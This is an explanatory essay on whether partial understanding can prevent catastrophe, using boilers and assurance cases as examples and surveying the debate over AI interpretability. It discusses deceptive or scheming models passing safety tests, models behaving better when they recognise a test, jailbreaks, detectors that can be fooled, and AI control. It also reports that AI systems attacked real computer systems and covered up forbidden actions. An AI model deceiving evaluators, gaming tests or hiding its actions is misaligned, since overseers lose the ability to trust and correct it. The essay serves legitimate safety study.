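# Can a system be understood well enough to prevent catastrophe without being understood fully?

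## What counts as understanding a system, and what preventing a catastrophe requires

Engineers, doctors and operators use many technologies that they only partly understand. Some of these can cause catastrophes, meaning failures too large or too irreversible to serve as lessons for the next attempt. People disagree about how much anyone must know about the inside of such a system to keep it safe. Some think partial knowledge combined with sensible precautions can be enough, while others think safety requires a full account of how the system works. The disagreement is sharpest over artificial intelligence (AI), because developers train AI models on data rather than designing their inner workings. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued in a 2025 essay that understanding those workings is urgent. The debate also draws on bridges, boilers, aircraft, medicines and reactors.

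A steam boiler shows why the question is open. Fire heats water in a closed vessel, and the shell bursts if the steam pressure rises too high. A relief valve limits the pressure. In a simple design, a spring holds a disc of area A over a hole with force F. When the steam's pressure above that of the outside air exceeds F/A, the steam lifts the disc and escapes. The fitter picks a spring that gives way well below the pressure at which he expects the shell to burst. This leaves a safety margin, which is the gap between the load people expect on a system and the load at which they believe it will fail.

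The fitter does not have to model the combustion, which is turbulent and hard to predict in detail. The valve only has to let steam out as fast as it forms, so the fitter only needs an upper limit on how fast the fire can make it. Turning a kilogram of hot water into steam takes about 2 megajoules, so a fire that delivers at most 1 megawatt makes at most about half a kilogram of steam a second, however the fuel burns. Other gaps in the fitter's knowledge would be dangerous. If the water runs low, the exposed plates overheat and weaken, and the shell can burst at a pressure the valve allows. The fitter also needs to know that a valve can rust shut.

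### Four meanings of "understanding"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word itself. Someone who claims to understand a boiler may mean any of these:

- Knowing the general principles. Heating water in a closed vessel raises the pressure. This is true of every boiler and settles little about a particular one.
- Predicting behaviour in a known range. A stoker who has run one boiler for years can tell how fast the gauge will climb for a given fire, in conditions like those of past years.
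- Knowing how the system fails. An inspector knows the hazards, the states or events from which serious harm can follow, such as low water or a stuck valve, and what brings them about.
- Knowing the whole mechanism. This is full mechanistic understanding: an account of how all of a system's parts produce its behaviour, with nothing relevant left unexplained.

Partial understanding is knowledge that supports some correct predictions or interventions but leaves part of the mechanism unexplained. Someone can have one kind of partial understanding without another. For example, a stoker who can predict how a boiler's gauge will move on an ordinary morning may know nothing about weakened plates. An inspector may recognize weakened plates but be poor at predicting the gauge.

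The same split occurs in AI. Kästner and Crook discuss CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers found that CLIP classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a paper label reading "phone" stuck on it. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this. Researchers then looked inside the network and found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This made the mistake easy to explain and predict, even though they had not learned how all of CLIP works.

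### Understanding as an ability, held in degrees

One influential view in philosophy is that understanding something takes an ability as well as knowledge of facts about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021), in its entry *Understanding*, attributes versions of this view to Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt. It gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of engines they have never seen and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. Alison Hills describes the ability as "cognitive control" over the link between a fact and its reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding in Epistemology*, she breaks this control into six abilities: to follow someone else's explanation, to give it in one's own words, to infer the result from the reason and the reason from the result, and to make both inferences in similar cases. A stoker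 who has heard that low water bursts boilers understands that fact, rather than merely knowing it, if he can work out that a leaking feed pipe is therefore dangerous, on this boiler or on another make.

Not everyone accepts that this distinguishes understanding from knowledge. Kareem Khalifa agrees that understanding involves abilities but calls them "especially unspecial", since scientists use them whenever they test one explanation against another. The dispute matters little for safety, which depends on whether people can make the right inferences in time.

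De Regt distinguishes the feeling of understanding from understanding itself, and argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly wrong. An operator's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they understand the plant. Correct predictions about unfamiliar cases are much better evidence.

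If understanding consists of abilities, people can have more or less of it, as Hills says of her six. Elgin goes further, arguing that someone can understand a subject to a degree even if one of their central beliefs about it is false. A child who thinks that humans descended from apes has some grasp of evolution, though strictly humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape. Copernicus wrongly believed that the Earth's orbit is a circle but still understood the planets better than Ptolemy had. Jonathan Kvanvig is stricter and tolerates false beliefs only at the edges of a subject. *Explicating objectual understanding* grades understanding on three scales: how well a person can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified the person is in relying on it.

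Elgin also defends the use of known falsehoods. Astronomers computing orbits may treat a planet as a point with no size, and a review of her book *True Enough* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews agrees that this does no damage in astronomy. But a falsehood is true enough only for some purposes. Elgin notes that some scientific models are accurate in nearly all cases, with a few outliers, while others are accurate mainly in the cases scientists care about. Snell's law, which gives the angle at which light bends on entering a new material, holds only for materials with the same properties in every direction, and most materials are not like that. The outliers that a scientist can ignore when studying a general pattern may include the case that causes an accident. For example, the assumption that a boiler's plates are as strong as when they were new is true enough for running the boiler this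 year, but relying on it for the next thirty years could be fatal.

### Epistemic opacity

Some processes are hard to understand because nobody can follow all their steps. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys (2008) gave the standard definition of this opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", and essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. His main example is the computer simulation, which performs so many calculations so fast that no human or group of humans could in practice reproduce them.

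Humphreys presented this opacity as new to theoretical science with the electronic computer. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) replies that people had long recognised opacity in his sense in nature, in society and in themselves, since they cannot access much of what their own brains do and can track only the inputs and outputs. Opacity also does not rule out knowledge. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) reports that philosophers have seldom disputed that simulations are opaque, but that several have argued that simulations still produce knowledge.

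Beisbart objects that Humphreys never says which elements are relevant. A scientist can know the result of every step if each step is a large chunk of the calculation, because there are few of them. If a single addition counts as a step, there are too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart proposes calling a method opaque to the degree that humans find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, also argues that opacity comes in degrees.

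Beisbart also objects to letting each person's interests decide what is relevant, because opacity would then be arbitrary. The objection has less force when the aim is to prevent a stated harm, because the relevant elements are then the ones on some path to that harm. Most of the chemistry of a boiler's flame plays no part in the ways the shell could still burst with the valve in place. But listing the paths to a harm requires knowing how the system fails. Someone who has never heard of overheated plates will leave the water level off the list. Much of the argument about AI is over whether anyone can make such a list for a system whose workings nobody can follow.

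### What prevention requires

Predicting a system completely means knowing what it will do in every condition it may meet. Preventing catastrophe means making sure that what it does in those conditions is never catastrophic. The second task is narrower, often much narrower. A guarantee that a boiler's pressure stays below 10 bar holds whether the pressure at noon is 3 bar or 7, and nobody has to know which. People can also secure the guarantee by changing the system. For example, a fitter who adds a valve to the boiler needs to understand the valve well but the fire only roughly.

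The difficult part is "every s in S", because much ordinary knowledge is about what usually happens. If a rule about a system is right in 99.99 per cent of cases, and the system runs a million times, the rule will be wrong about a hundred times. That is an excellent record for a music recommender, but if the system can do irreversible damage, its safety depends on what happens in those hundred runs. S also includes conditions that have never occurred, where past performance is least helpful. No one can promise absolute safety across all conditions, so in practice people settle for a very low probability of catastrophe, but that probability still has to account for rare and new conditions.

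*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions a network that identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a network could do very well on photographs like those it learned from, but there would be little reason to trust it to identify a fish in the sea.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

People who argue about understanding and safety often slide between three different claims.

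The first claim is that nobody can reliably prevent a catastrophe without fully understanding the system. A single dangerous system that people keep safe with partial understanding refutes this as a general claim, and the boiler looks like one. A defender can still argue that full understanding is necessary for some class of systems, such as very capable AI models, but would then have to explain what sets that class apart.

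Full understanding is probably not enough to prevent a catastrophe, even with a boiler. A stoker may know exactly why the shell is about to burst but be unable to reach the fire in time, or an owner may know the danger and run the boiler anyway because stopping costs money.

The weakest claim is that more understanding helps, and one can accept it while rejecting the other two. Given Keil's findings, even this claim isn't obviously true, because an operator who learns a little and becomes overconfident could be worse off than one who is simply cautious.

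Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. Kästner and Crook write that safety requires understanding how an AI system's parts work together as a whole. The CLIP case shows that such insight helps, but not that it was necessary, since a tester who thought of sticking labels on fruit would have found the fault from outside. They also argue that no one can test a complex model exhaustively because the range of possible inputs is too large. This is a good reason to want something besides black-box testing, which judges a system only by its inputs and outputs, but it does not establish whether that has to be understanding, or how much understanding is needed. Similarly, the fact that people have managed without a full account of some machine does not show that a fuller one would have saved no lives.

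### How language models are trained, and why they are opaque

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers start with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetical operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. A large model has billions of them. The weights begin as random numbers, so the first predictions are useless. Training software splits a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), feeds the network the beginning of a passage, and has it assign a probability to every token that might come next. The software then compares the prediction with the actual next token. If the network gave that token probability p, the usual penalty, or loss, is L = −ln p. For example, if the text continues "the water began to" with "boil", a network that gave "boil" a probability of 0.02 has a loss of about 3.9, and one that gave it 0.5 has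 a loss of about 0.7.

Calculus shows, for each weight w, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss, and the software moves every weight a small step in the better direction:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. After a great many repetitions, the network writes fluent prose. In further training, people or automatic checks score the model's whole answers, and the same kind of adjustment turns the text predictor into an assistant.

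Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. The network uses them to process each new input layer by layer, producing temporary numbers called activations, which are its working state for that input.

The developers' code describes the arithmetic and the training procedure, but it contains no rule for translating French or declining a dangerous request. Those abilities are in the weights, which no person wrote. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe neural networks as grown rather than built. Sharkey and colleagues observe that developers need to design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

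Neural networks are poorly understood even though, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress, researchers can read every number exactly, repeat any run and change any value they like. A flame, by contrast, is hard to understand partly because it is hard to measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain what is missing with three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr: what a machine computes and why, which algorithm it uses, and how the hardware carries out the algorithm. People know nearly everything about neural networks at the bottom level and much less at the two above it. Knowing every part of a network is therefore not full mechanistic understanding. Someone who had every weight of a model, and nothing else, might be unable to say what it would do next without running it.

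### The basic tools for looking inside

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. Sharkey and colleagues say that people understand a network when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals with it. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs comes close to full understanding, but a practical goal, such as removing one unwanted behaviour, may require only a small part of that understanding.

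One way to understand a network is to take it apart, guess what each part does, and test the guesses. This can work very well on a small scale. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, and found that it had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves. No one had built the method into the network, and people understood it only afterwards. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, warn against expecting one correct way to divide up a network. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the true one, and the best way to divide a network similarly depends on what the researcher wants to predict or change.

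Single neurons are poor units of analysis because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers instead look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for recognisable concepts. They usually picture a feature as a direction in the space of possible activations. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use this to store more features than they have dimensions, which works as long as few features are active at once.

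A sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling such features apart. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector a as a combination of a few features from a large learned list:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a direction in the list, and each f measures how strongly the corresponding feature is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while pushing most f values to zero. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature and try to name it.

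Autoencoders, which describe a model's activity as a list of features, leave a good deal out. Sharkey and colleagues' January 2025 review describes a test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in which researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with a reconstruction built from 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The errors were not purely random, so the method may systematically miss some of the structure. The list also depends on the text used to build it. Autoencoders trained on general text generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts had them. These gaps are worrying for someone trying to rule out a catastrophe, because a list can account for most of a model's activity and still omit the pattern that leads to harm.

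Features describe what a network represents at some point in its processing, but further work is needed to show how the network computes with them. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. To check a proposed circuit, researchers alter one of its parts and see whether the output changes as they predicted. Williams and colleagues note that such checks rely on the model's behaviour, so the usual contrast between studying behaviour and studying mechanisms is exaggerated.

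A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from a network's internal activity, such as whether the statement the model is processing is true. They collect labelled examples, record the model's activations on each, and fit a formula that separates examples with the property from those without it. Like the boiler's pressure gauge, a probe gives one reading and can be used without understanding the rest of the machine. But steam pressure acts directly on a gauge, whereas a probe picks up whatever accompanied the property in its training examples. Sharkey and colleagues list as an open problem that probes find correlations in the activations, which may not be the quantities that drive the model's behaviour. A probe can therefore be accurate on every example its makers tried and still give a false reading in a situation that differs from them.

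## The case that safety needs deep understanding

Several researchers argue that nobody can make advanced AI safe without understanding it far better than anyone does now. They disagree about how much understanding would be enough, and most would accept less than a full account of how it works.

### Behaviour does not settle what is inside

Training might unintentionally produce a model that deceives people and seeks power. Developers look for this by questioning the model and watching what it does. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei thinks such evidence is unreliable because the kind of model they are looking for would try to deceive them. He compares the method to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. An interrogator may learn something from the answers, but a terrorist has reason to answer as an innocent person would.

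A little probability theory shows how strong this point is. Suppose a developer starts out thinking that a model is deceptive with probability p. An honest model always passes a certain test, and a deceptive one passes with probability q. After a pass, the probability of deceit is:

P(deceptive | pass) = pq / (pq + 1 − p)

Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being deceptive, and an honest model always passes the safety test. If a deceptive model passes one time in five, a pass lowers the probability of deceit to about 2 per cent. But if a deceptive model recognises the test and always passes, the probability stays at 10 per cent, however many such tests the developer runs.

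Amodei makes a similar argument about misuse. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find jailbreaks, tricks that get round the refusals. At present, the only way to discover a jailbreak is to try it. Amodei suggests that developers might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically if they could see inside the model.

The comparison with a terrorist understates what behavioural testing can do. Besides questioning a suspect, an investigator can check his story against records or give him an opportunity that looks unobserved. Developers can run similar tests on a model, as long as it does not recognise them as tests. Amodei's argument does establish that developers need some evidence that a deceptive model cannot fake. Evidence from inside the model is a natural candidate, but it only has to separate deceptive models from honest ones, not explain how the model translates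 French. A good probe might be enough, but showing that it still works on a model better at hiding than any the probe was trained on could require a lot of understanding.

Amodei also calls people's ignorance of how AI works "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". This seems too strong. *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), a newsletter essay that is otherwise sympathetic to interpretability, points out that people ran steam engines for a long time without knowing the underlying mechanics. Amodei himself says in his footnotes that people understand some systems, such as economies and human brain development, in principle but not in detail, and can sometimes control them. His argument is better when he considers AI's power as well as people's ignorance of it. He expects AI systems to become central to the economy and national security and to act with great autonomy, and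 he finds it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work.

Avoiding total ignorance is a modest demand. Amodei describes a scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, but he would use it as a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. Developers would scan the model, treat the problems they found and scan again, as doctors do with an MRI. A doctor can read a scan without knowing what every cell is doing. Amodei also says that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter" and that each advance improves the odds.

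### Where Anthropic's 2027 goal stands

In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The company later set a more modest target in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the February 2026 wording, which said that by 1 October interpretability should add "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" to its assessments of its models. Anthropic had only moderate confidence in this part of the assessments, compared with high confidence in the other parts.

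On 19 October, Anthropic (2026) reported that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, include evidence from interpretability. It then retired the goal in its current form while it considers which goals are most effective for alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. Including this evidence is progress, but it is well short of reliably detecting most problems.

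*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a larger change that December. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks' mechanisms fully, but over the previous year it had moved substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers may learn less from what a model writes. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

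The team has therefore moved away from seeking full understanding, while growing more worried about the problem Amodei raised. Outward behaviour is becoming a worse guide to a model's safety, so the team looks inside the model for particular kinds of trouble.

### Fixes that stop working

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, still defends the older goal of fully understanding neural networks. He argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that this would, among other benefits, make diagnosis easier. Programmers with a faulty program can add print statements, which display a value as the program runs. Each statement gives a few bits of information, and the overall picture can mislead. With a debugger, programmers can stop the program anywhere and inspect its state, which often exposes wrong assumptions they didn't know they were making. Gao thinks external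 tests of a model are like print statements, especially tests for scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers.

A yes-or-no test gives at most one bit of information, so singling out one explanation from a thousand takes only about ten well-chosen tests. But the tests cannot single out an explanation that nobody has thought of, and a debugger helps most in that case.

Programmers also use debuggers on programs they don't fully understand, examining the faulty part and leaving the rest alone. Gao's comparison therefore seems to support the ability to inspect any part when necessary, which is a weaker requirement than understanding every part. But a debugger is useful because a program's variables have names and a programmer can read its source code. The numbers in a neural network have no names, so researchers might have to label most of the network before they could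 inspect any part on demand.

Gao also argues that a fix is less dependable when developers don't know why it works. Suppose a model lies in some situations, its developers train it not to, and the lies stop. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned which lies get caught. Gao compares these developers to someone who gets broken software working by switching vaguely relevant settings on and off. The repair may last for years or fail at the next update, and he cannot tell which. Someone who knew why it worked would have a better idea of which changes would break it. Gao expects future AI to look very different from current models, so developers will have to rely on today's fixes in untested conditions.

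This is a good argument for understanding why a fix works, but less clearly one for understanding everything else. A boiler fitter, for instance, doesn't need to know how flames work to list the changes that would make a relief valve fail. AI is harder because training a model not to lie changes the same weights the model uses for all its other tasks, so the fix has no clear boundary. Nobody knows whether explaining one fix would require explaining a small part of the model or most of it.

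Gao concedes that he has no watertight definition of full understanding and that it may be impossible, though he thinks researchers can measure progress towards it. A commenter on his post argues that full understanding is impossible if it means that some person can answer any question about the model, because a model learns much of the world's detail and no person can keep all of it in mind. Having plenty of time for each question would not help, because to be certain of an answer the person would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model overturns it.

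Gao could settle for answers that are well supported but not certain, but the commenter has become less optimistic about these too. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, and some parts counteract the answer that the rest of the network promotes. Both effects make it hard to tell from experiments what any part contributes. The commenter also asks why a programme that has given up certainty should still be called ambitious.

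Another commenter argues that many safety methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then train or select models to reduce that signal. This favours both models that behave well and models whose bad behaviour no longer triggers the signal. People who understood what produced the signal could correct the cause, and might be harder to fool. If this is right, deeper understanding is worth pursuing even if it is never complete.

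### What an assurance case requires

Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power have their own reasons for distrusting tests. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that testing is not enough and that engineers need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the critical properties required of it. Testing falls short partly because failures have to be so rare. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can establish such a rate by running one system and waiting.

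Their method, Assurance 2.0, sets out the reasons for trusting a system in an assurance case. This generalises the safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a boiler, the case might go like this:

- The top claim is that the shell will not burst in service.
- The argument splits this into subclaims: the pressure stays below what sound plates can bear, and the plates stay sound. The subclaims must together entail the top claim, so the engineer also has to defend a side-claim that shells burst in no other way.
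- The evidence includes an inspector's record that the valve lifted at 8 bar on 1 March. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the measured claim. The useful claim is that the valve will lift at 8 bar whenever necessary until the next inspection, and getting from one to the other takes a theory of how valves stick.
- Defeaters are doubts aimed at any point in the case, for example that this boiler's water rusts valves unusually fast. The engineer must refute each one or accept it as a remaining risk.

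Bloomfield and Rushby judge evidence by how much it adds to confidence in a claim, and they ask whether it would support the opposite claim equally well. Passing a test that a deceptive model always passes would be no evidence that a model isn't deceptive. They also want the argument to be indefeasible, meaning that nobody can think of new information that would change the verdict.

For conventional software, that standard comes close to requiring full understanding, because engineers show that software meets its specification largely by understanding how it works in every circumstance. Bloomfield and Rushby say this is seldom feasible for behaviour that a system has learned. They would instead treat the AI as an untrusted black box and surround it with guards, components that check its behaviour as it runs. If engineers can mark out a region of operation in which the whole system stays safe,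 a guard may need only a few outside measurements to keep it there. Operators monitor a reactor core this way, through a few readings of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity, without detailed sensing of its interior. The guard is the part that engineers need to understand well, like the relief valve on a boiler.

The scheme works best when people can say what the harm would look like. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that correct behaviour is hard to specify or check for in a general-purpose assistant, which might do almost any task a person does at a computer. The guard may then need AI of its own, and engineers cannot assume that two different systems will fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby also regard superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as remote, so their work offers limited help to someone who expects it soon.

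Their account of aviation is a reason not to treat mechanism as the main thing to know. They say that no modern aircraft has crashed because its implementation failed to meet its safety requirements, and that the problems have come from requirements that missed or mishandled a hazard. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, they say, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor measuring the wing's angle to the airflow. With a complete account of the software, the designers could have found out what it would do with a false reading, but only if they had thought to ask.

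### Understanding the system as a whole

Kästner and Crook argue that people need to understand how an AI system works as a whole to anticipate what it will do in unfamiliar conditions. Many methods for explaining AI deal with one decision at a time. LIME, for instance, fits a simple model that shows which features of an input mattered most to a given classification. Kästner and Crook argue that even a large number of such explanations does not reveal how the whole system works.

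Their main example is a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues found neurons that responded to curves and traced their connections back through five layers to the input. They used artificial images to check that the neurons responded to curves in general, not just particular curved objects. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, following the same design, and it responded to images much as the original did. The algorithm takes a few sentences to describe, though about 50,000 parameters implement it. The network detects lines and rough curves, then combines them into curves.

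Kästner and Crook say that researchers do not have to explain a model down to its parameters, and that fairly abstract descriptions will often be enough. They also accept that the effort may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. They want something like a map of the whole network in moderate detail. The study of curves is good evidence that researchers can map part of an image network, but much weaker evidence that they can map a whole language model. It did not test whether such a map would prevent accidents.

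Safety may require understanding more of a model than the parts that bear on the hazard, because it is hard to know which parts are relevant before looking at the others. This holds even though someone worried about weapons has little use for a description of how the model handles French grammar. An exchange in October 2026 illustrates the difficulty. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a claim by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, that networks look opaque largely because of bad tools and a failure of imagination. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning.

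Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that it would still be hard to guarantee a complete picture. A neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with one that represents socks. The example is fanciful, but GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and a plan could involve larger groups.

How much of a model people need to understand depends on their aim. Someone who wants to prove by inspection that a model contains no dangerous plan needs to understand nearly all of it, because any unexplained part might contain one. People may need to understand far less to find one dangerous plan, or to limit the damage that any plan could do.

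### Alchemy and the call to stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw the most drastic conclusion, that AI development should stop. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call present AI practice alchemy rather than science, and compare making superintelligence safe to the hardest parts of running nuclear reactors, space probes and computer security.

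The comparison with alchemy is fair in some ways. Alchemists knew how to do many things, including distil liquids and make strong acids, but they had no theory they could use to work out which of their other hopes were impossible. AI developers have methods that reliably produce capable models, but no theory for predicting what aims a new model will have.

The argument calls for a science that lets researchers predict whether a design will be safe, which is different from a full account of one model. Thermodynamics limits how much work any heat engine can get from a given amount of heat, without describing any particular engine's parts. Conversely, a researcher could explain every neuron in one network and still be unable to predict what the next network would do.

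Practice often comes before theory. *The Beauty of Something Grown* recounts how thermodynamics came out of efforts to understand steam engines. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that when a boiler burst, other people were still alive to study the wreckage. This is a serious answer, but it means that the charge of alchemy justifies a halt only if the first serious failure would be final and safeguards built without a mature science would not hold. Someone could reject either premise and still agree that AI developers are alchemists.

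### Principled work and small improvements

In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and would focus on more immediately useful safety work. Richard Ngo, who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected in the online discussion that followed. He complained that a generation of safety researchers had become "marginalist", and that much of the field was not even trying to do the kind of work that could solve misalignment. He also doubted that researchers make breakthroughs by asking what each project will achieve, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world.

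Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that many people believe small improvements can reduce the risk substantially, and that the vast majority of progress happens this way. He listed methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning and using AI control, meaning safeguards designed to prevent harm even if a model is trying to cause it. He argued that these methods could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps no one would know in advance that they would work.

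Ngo then clarified his position, which is milder than his first comment suggests. He puts the chance of doom below 50 per cent and does not think survival depends on someone understanding intelligence from first principles. But he thinks engineering-type work reduces risk only if people get lucky, and that it can easily do harm. He prefers science-type work, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise beforehand. He considers mechanistic interpretability one of only about two robustly good areas of AI safety.

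Shah found this combination of views strange. He thinks that success in complex situations usually follows a logistic curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here P is the probability of success and x is how well people have prepared. The slope of the curve is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50 per cent and about 0.01 when P is 1 per cent. A small improvement in preparation therefore raises the probability of success about 25 times as much in the first case as in the second. Someone who thinks the chance of success is moderate should expect ordinary engineering to help a lot.

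Ngo could answer this by saying that people cannot tell which changes are improvements. Shah considers this view but doubts that many people hold it, though Ngo comes close to it when he warns about harmful effects. Shah replies that any part of the field, including the scientific part, has at least a 10 per cent chance of making things worse, although he agrees that scientific work is less likely to.

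Ngo and Shah's underlying disagreement seems to be over whether people must know that a system is safe before they rely on it. Ngo would rather not depend on luck, while Shah is willing to use methods whose success may become clear only afterwards. Even if Ngo is right, principled understanding could let people know in advance that a system is safe without explaining everything in the model.

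## The case that partial understanding is enough

People who think partial understanding can be enough disagree about how to make up for what isn't understood. Some would combine several imperfect methods, so that one catches what another misses. Others would study a model's large-scale behaviour and leave most of its parts unexplained. AI companies have also begun to argue that a model is safe for each use separately, which reduces how much they need to know.

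### Combining imperfect methods

Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once hoped that researchers would understand everything important inside a model. He had worked out how a small network did modular addition, and he thought the same approach might explain much of what larger ones do. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that this hope had not worked out. He thinks large models are too messy, and he does not expect anyone to understand one so thoroughly that the unexplained part is too small to contain deception. He used to see a low chance that interpretability would matter enormously, but now thinks it is likely to matter moderately.

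Nanda once believed, like Amodei, that looking inside models was a realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards, but in May 2025 he argued against this. He agrees that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but he thinks interpretability has comparable ones, even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. Networks store features in overlapping patterns, and the tools for separating them leave errors. Researchers who find no sign of deception may therefore have missed it, and Nanda asks whether they would have to understand 90 per cent of the model or 99.99 per cent to be sure. He wants people to hold both methods to the same standard.

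Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean roughly a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He thinks no current method, internal or external, offers this against superintelligence. He told 80,000 Hours that guaranteeing a network isn't deceptive would be like guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. If he is right, people could decline to build superintelligence, hope that weaker AI systems find better safety methods first, or deploy it with safeguards that may fail. Nanda therefore claims only that partial understanding is enough to lower the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept everything he says about the tools and still conclude that nobody should build superintelligence.

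Nanda is more hopeful about AI systems that are powerful enough to transform the world but fall short of superintelligence, which he expects to be easier to evaluate and control. If developers can be fairly confident that one generation of AI isn't sabotaging them, they might use it to help check the next, though he admits this may not work. The risk can compound over successive handovers. If each is safe with probability 0.95, the probability that ten in a row are all safe is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. The plan works much better if each trustworthy generation improves the checks on the next, but nobody knows whether it will. Nanda isn't very confident in his pessimism, because he finds it hard to predict what thousands of AI researchers working on interpretability might discover.

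One commenter on his argument thought he was too generous to behavioural methods. Asking a model about its hidden goals has worked surprisingly well in experiments, but the researchers had not put much effort into making the model's answers look good, as AI companies do. A commercial model might therefore learn to say reassuring things long before its activations looked reassuring. Another commenter replied that research on AI control usually assumes neither kind of evidence works. It relies mostly on what a model is unable to do, which training the model to sound friendly does not affect.

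### Why DeepMind's team changed course

Nanda's team gave up the goal of complete reverse-engineering in December 2025, partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on them, and at first measured progress by how accurately a short list of features could reconstruct a model's activity. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says he learned little in the first half of 2024. The reconstructions became more accurate, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before an autoencoder was useful for safety.

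The team then tried a different measure, which it calls a proxy task. A proxy task has a clear result, and researchers can attempt it on current models as a stand-in for what they hope to do with future ones. Using these tasks, the team soon found that autoencoders were good at discovering things nobody had expected, but worse than simple probes at detecting something researchers already had in mind.

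Newer models also made proxy tasks more realistic. Until recently, researchers could mostly only speculate about models that behave better because they recognise a test. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 began doing this, researchers could partly suppress the behaviour with a very simple method, without anything close to a full understanding of the model. The team concluded that interpretability's useful results had come from highly incomplete understanding, and that near-complete understanding was still far off.

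A proxy task can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model when it writes something like "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that lied strategically. To choose a good proxy, researchers therefore need some idea of how future models will deceive people, and they have to get it from existing models, which may deceive in other ways.

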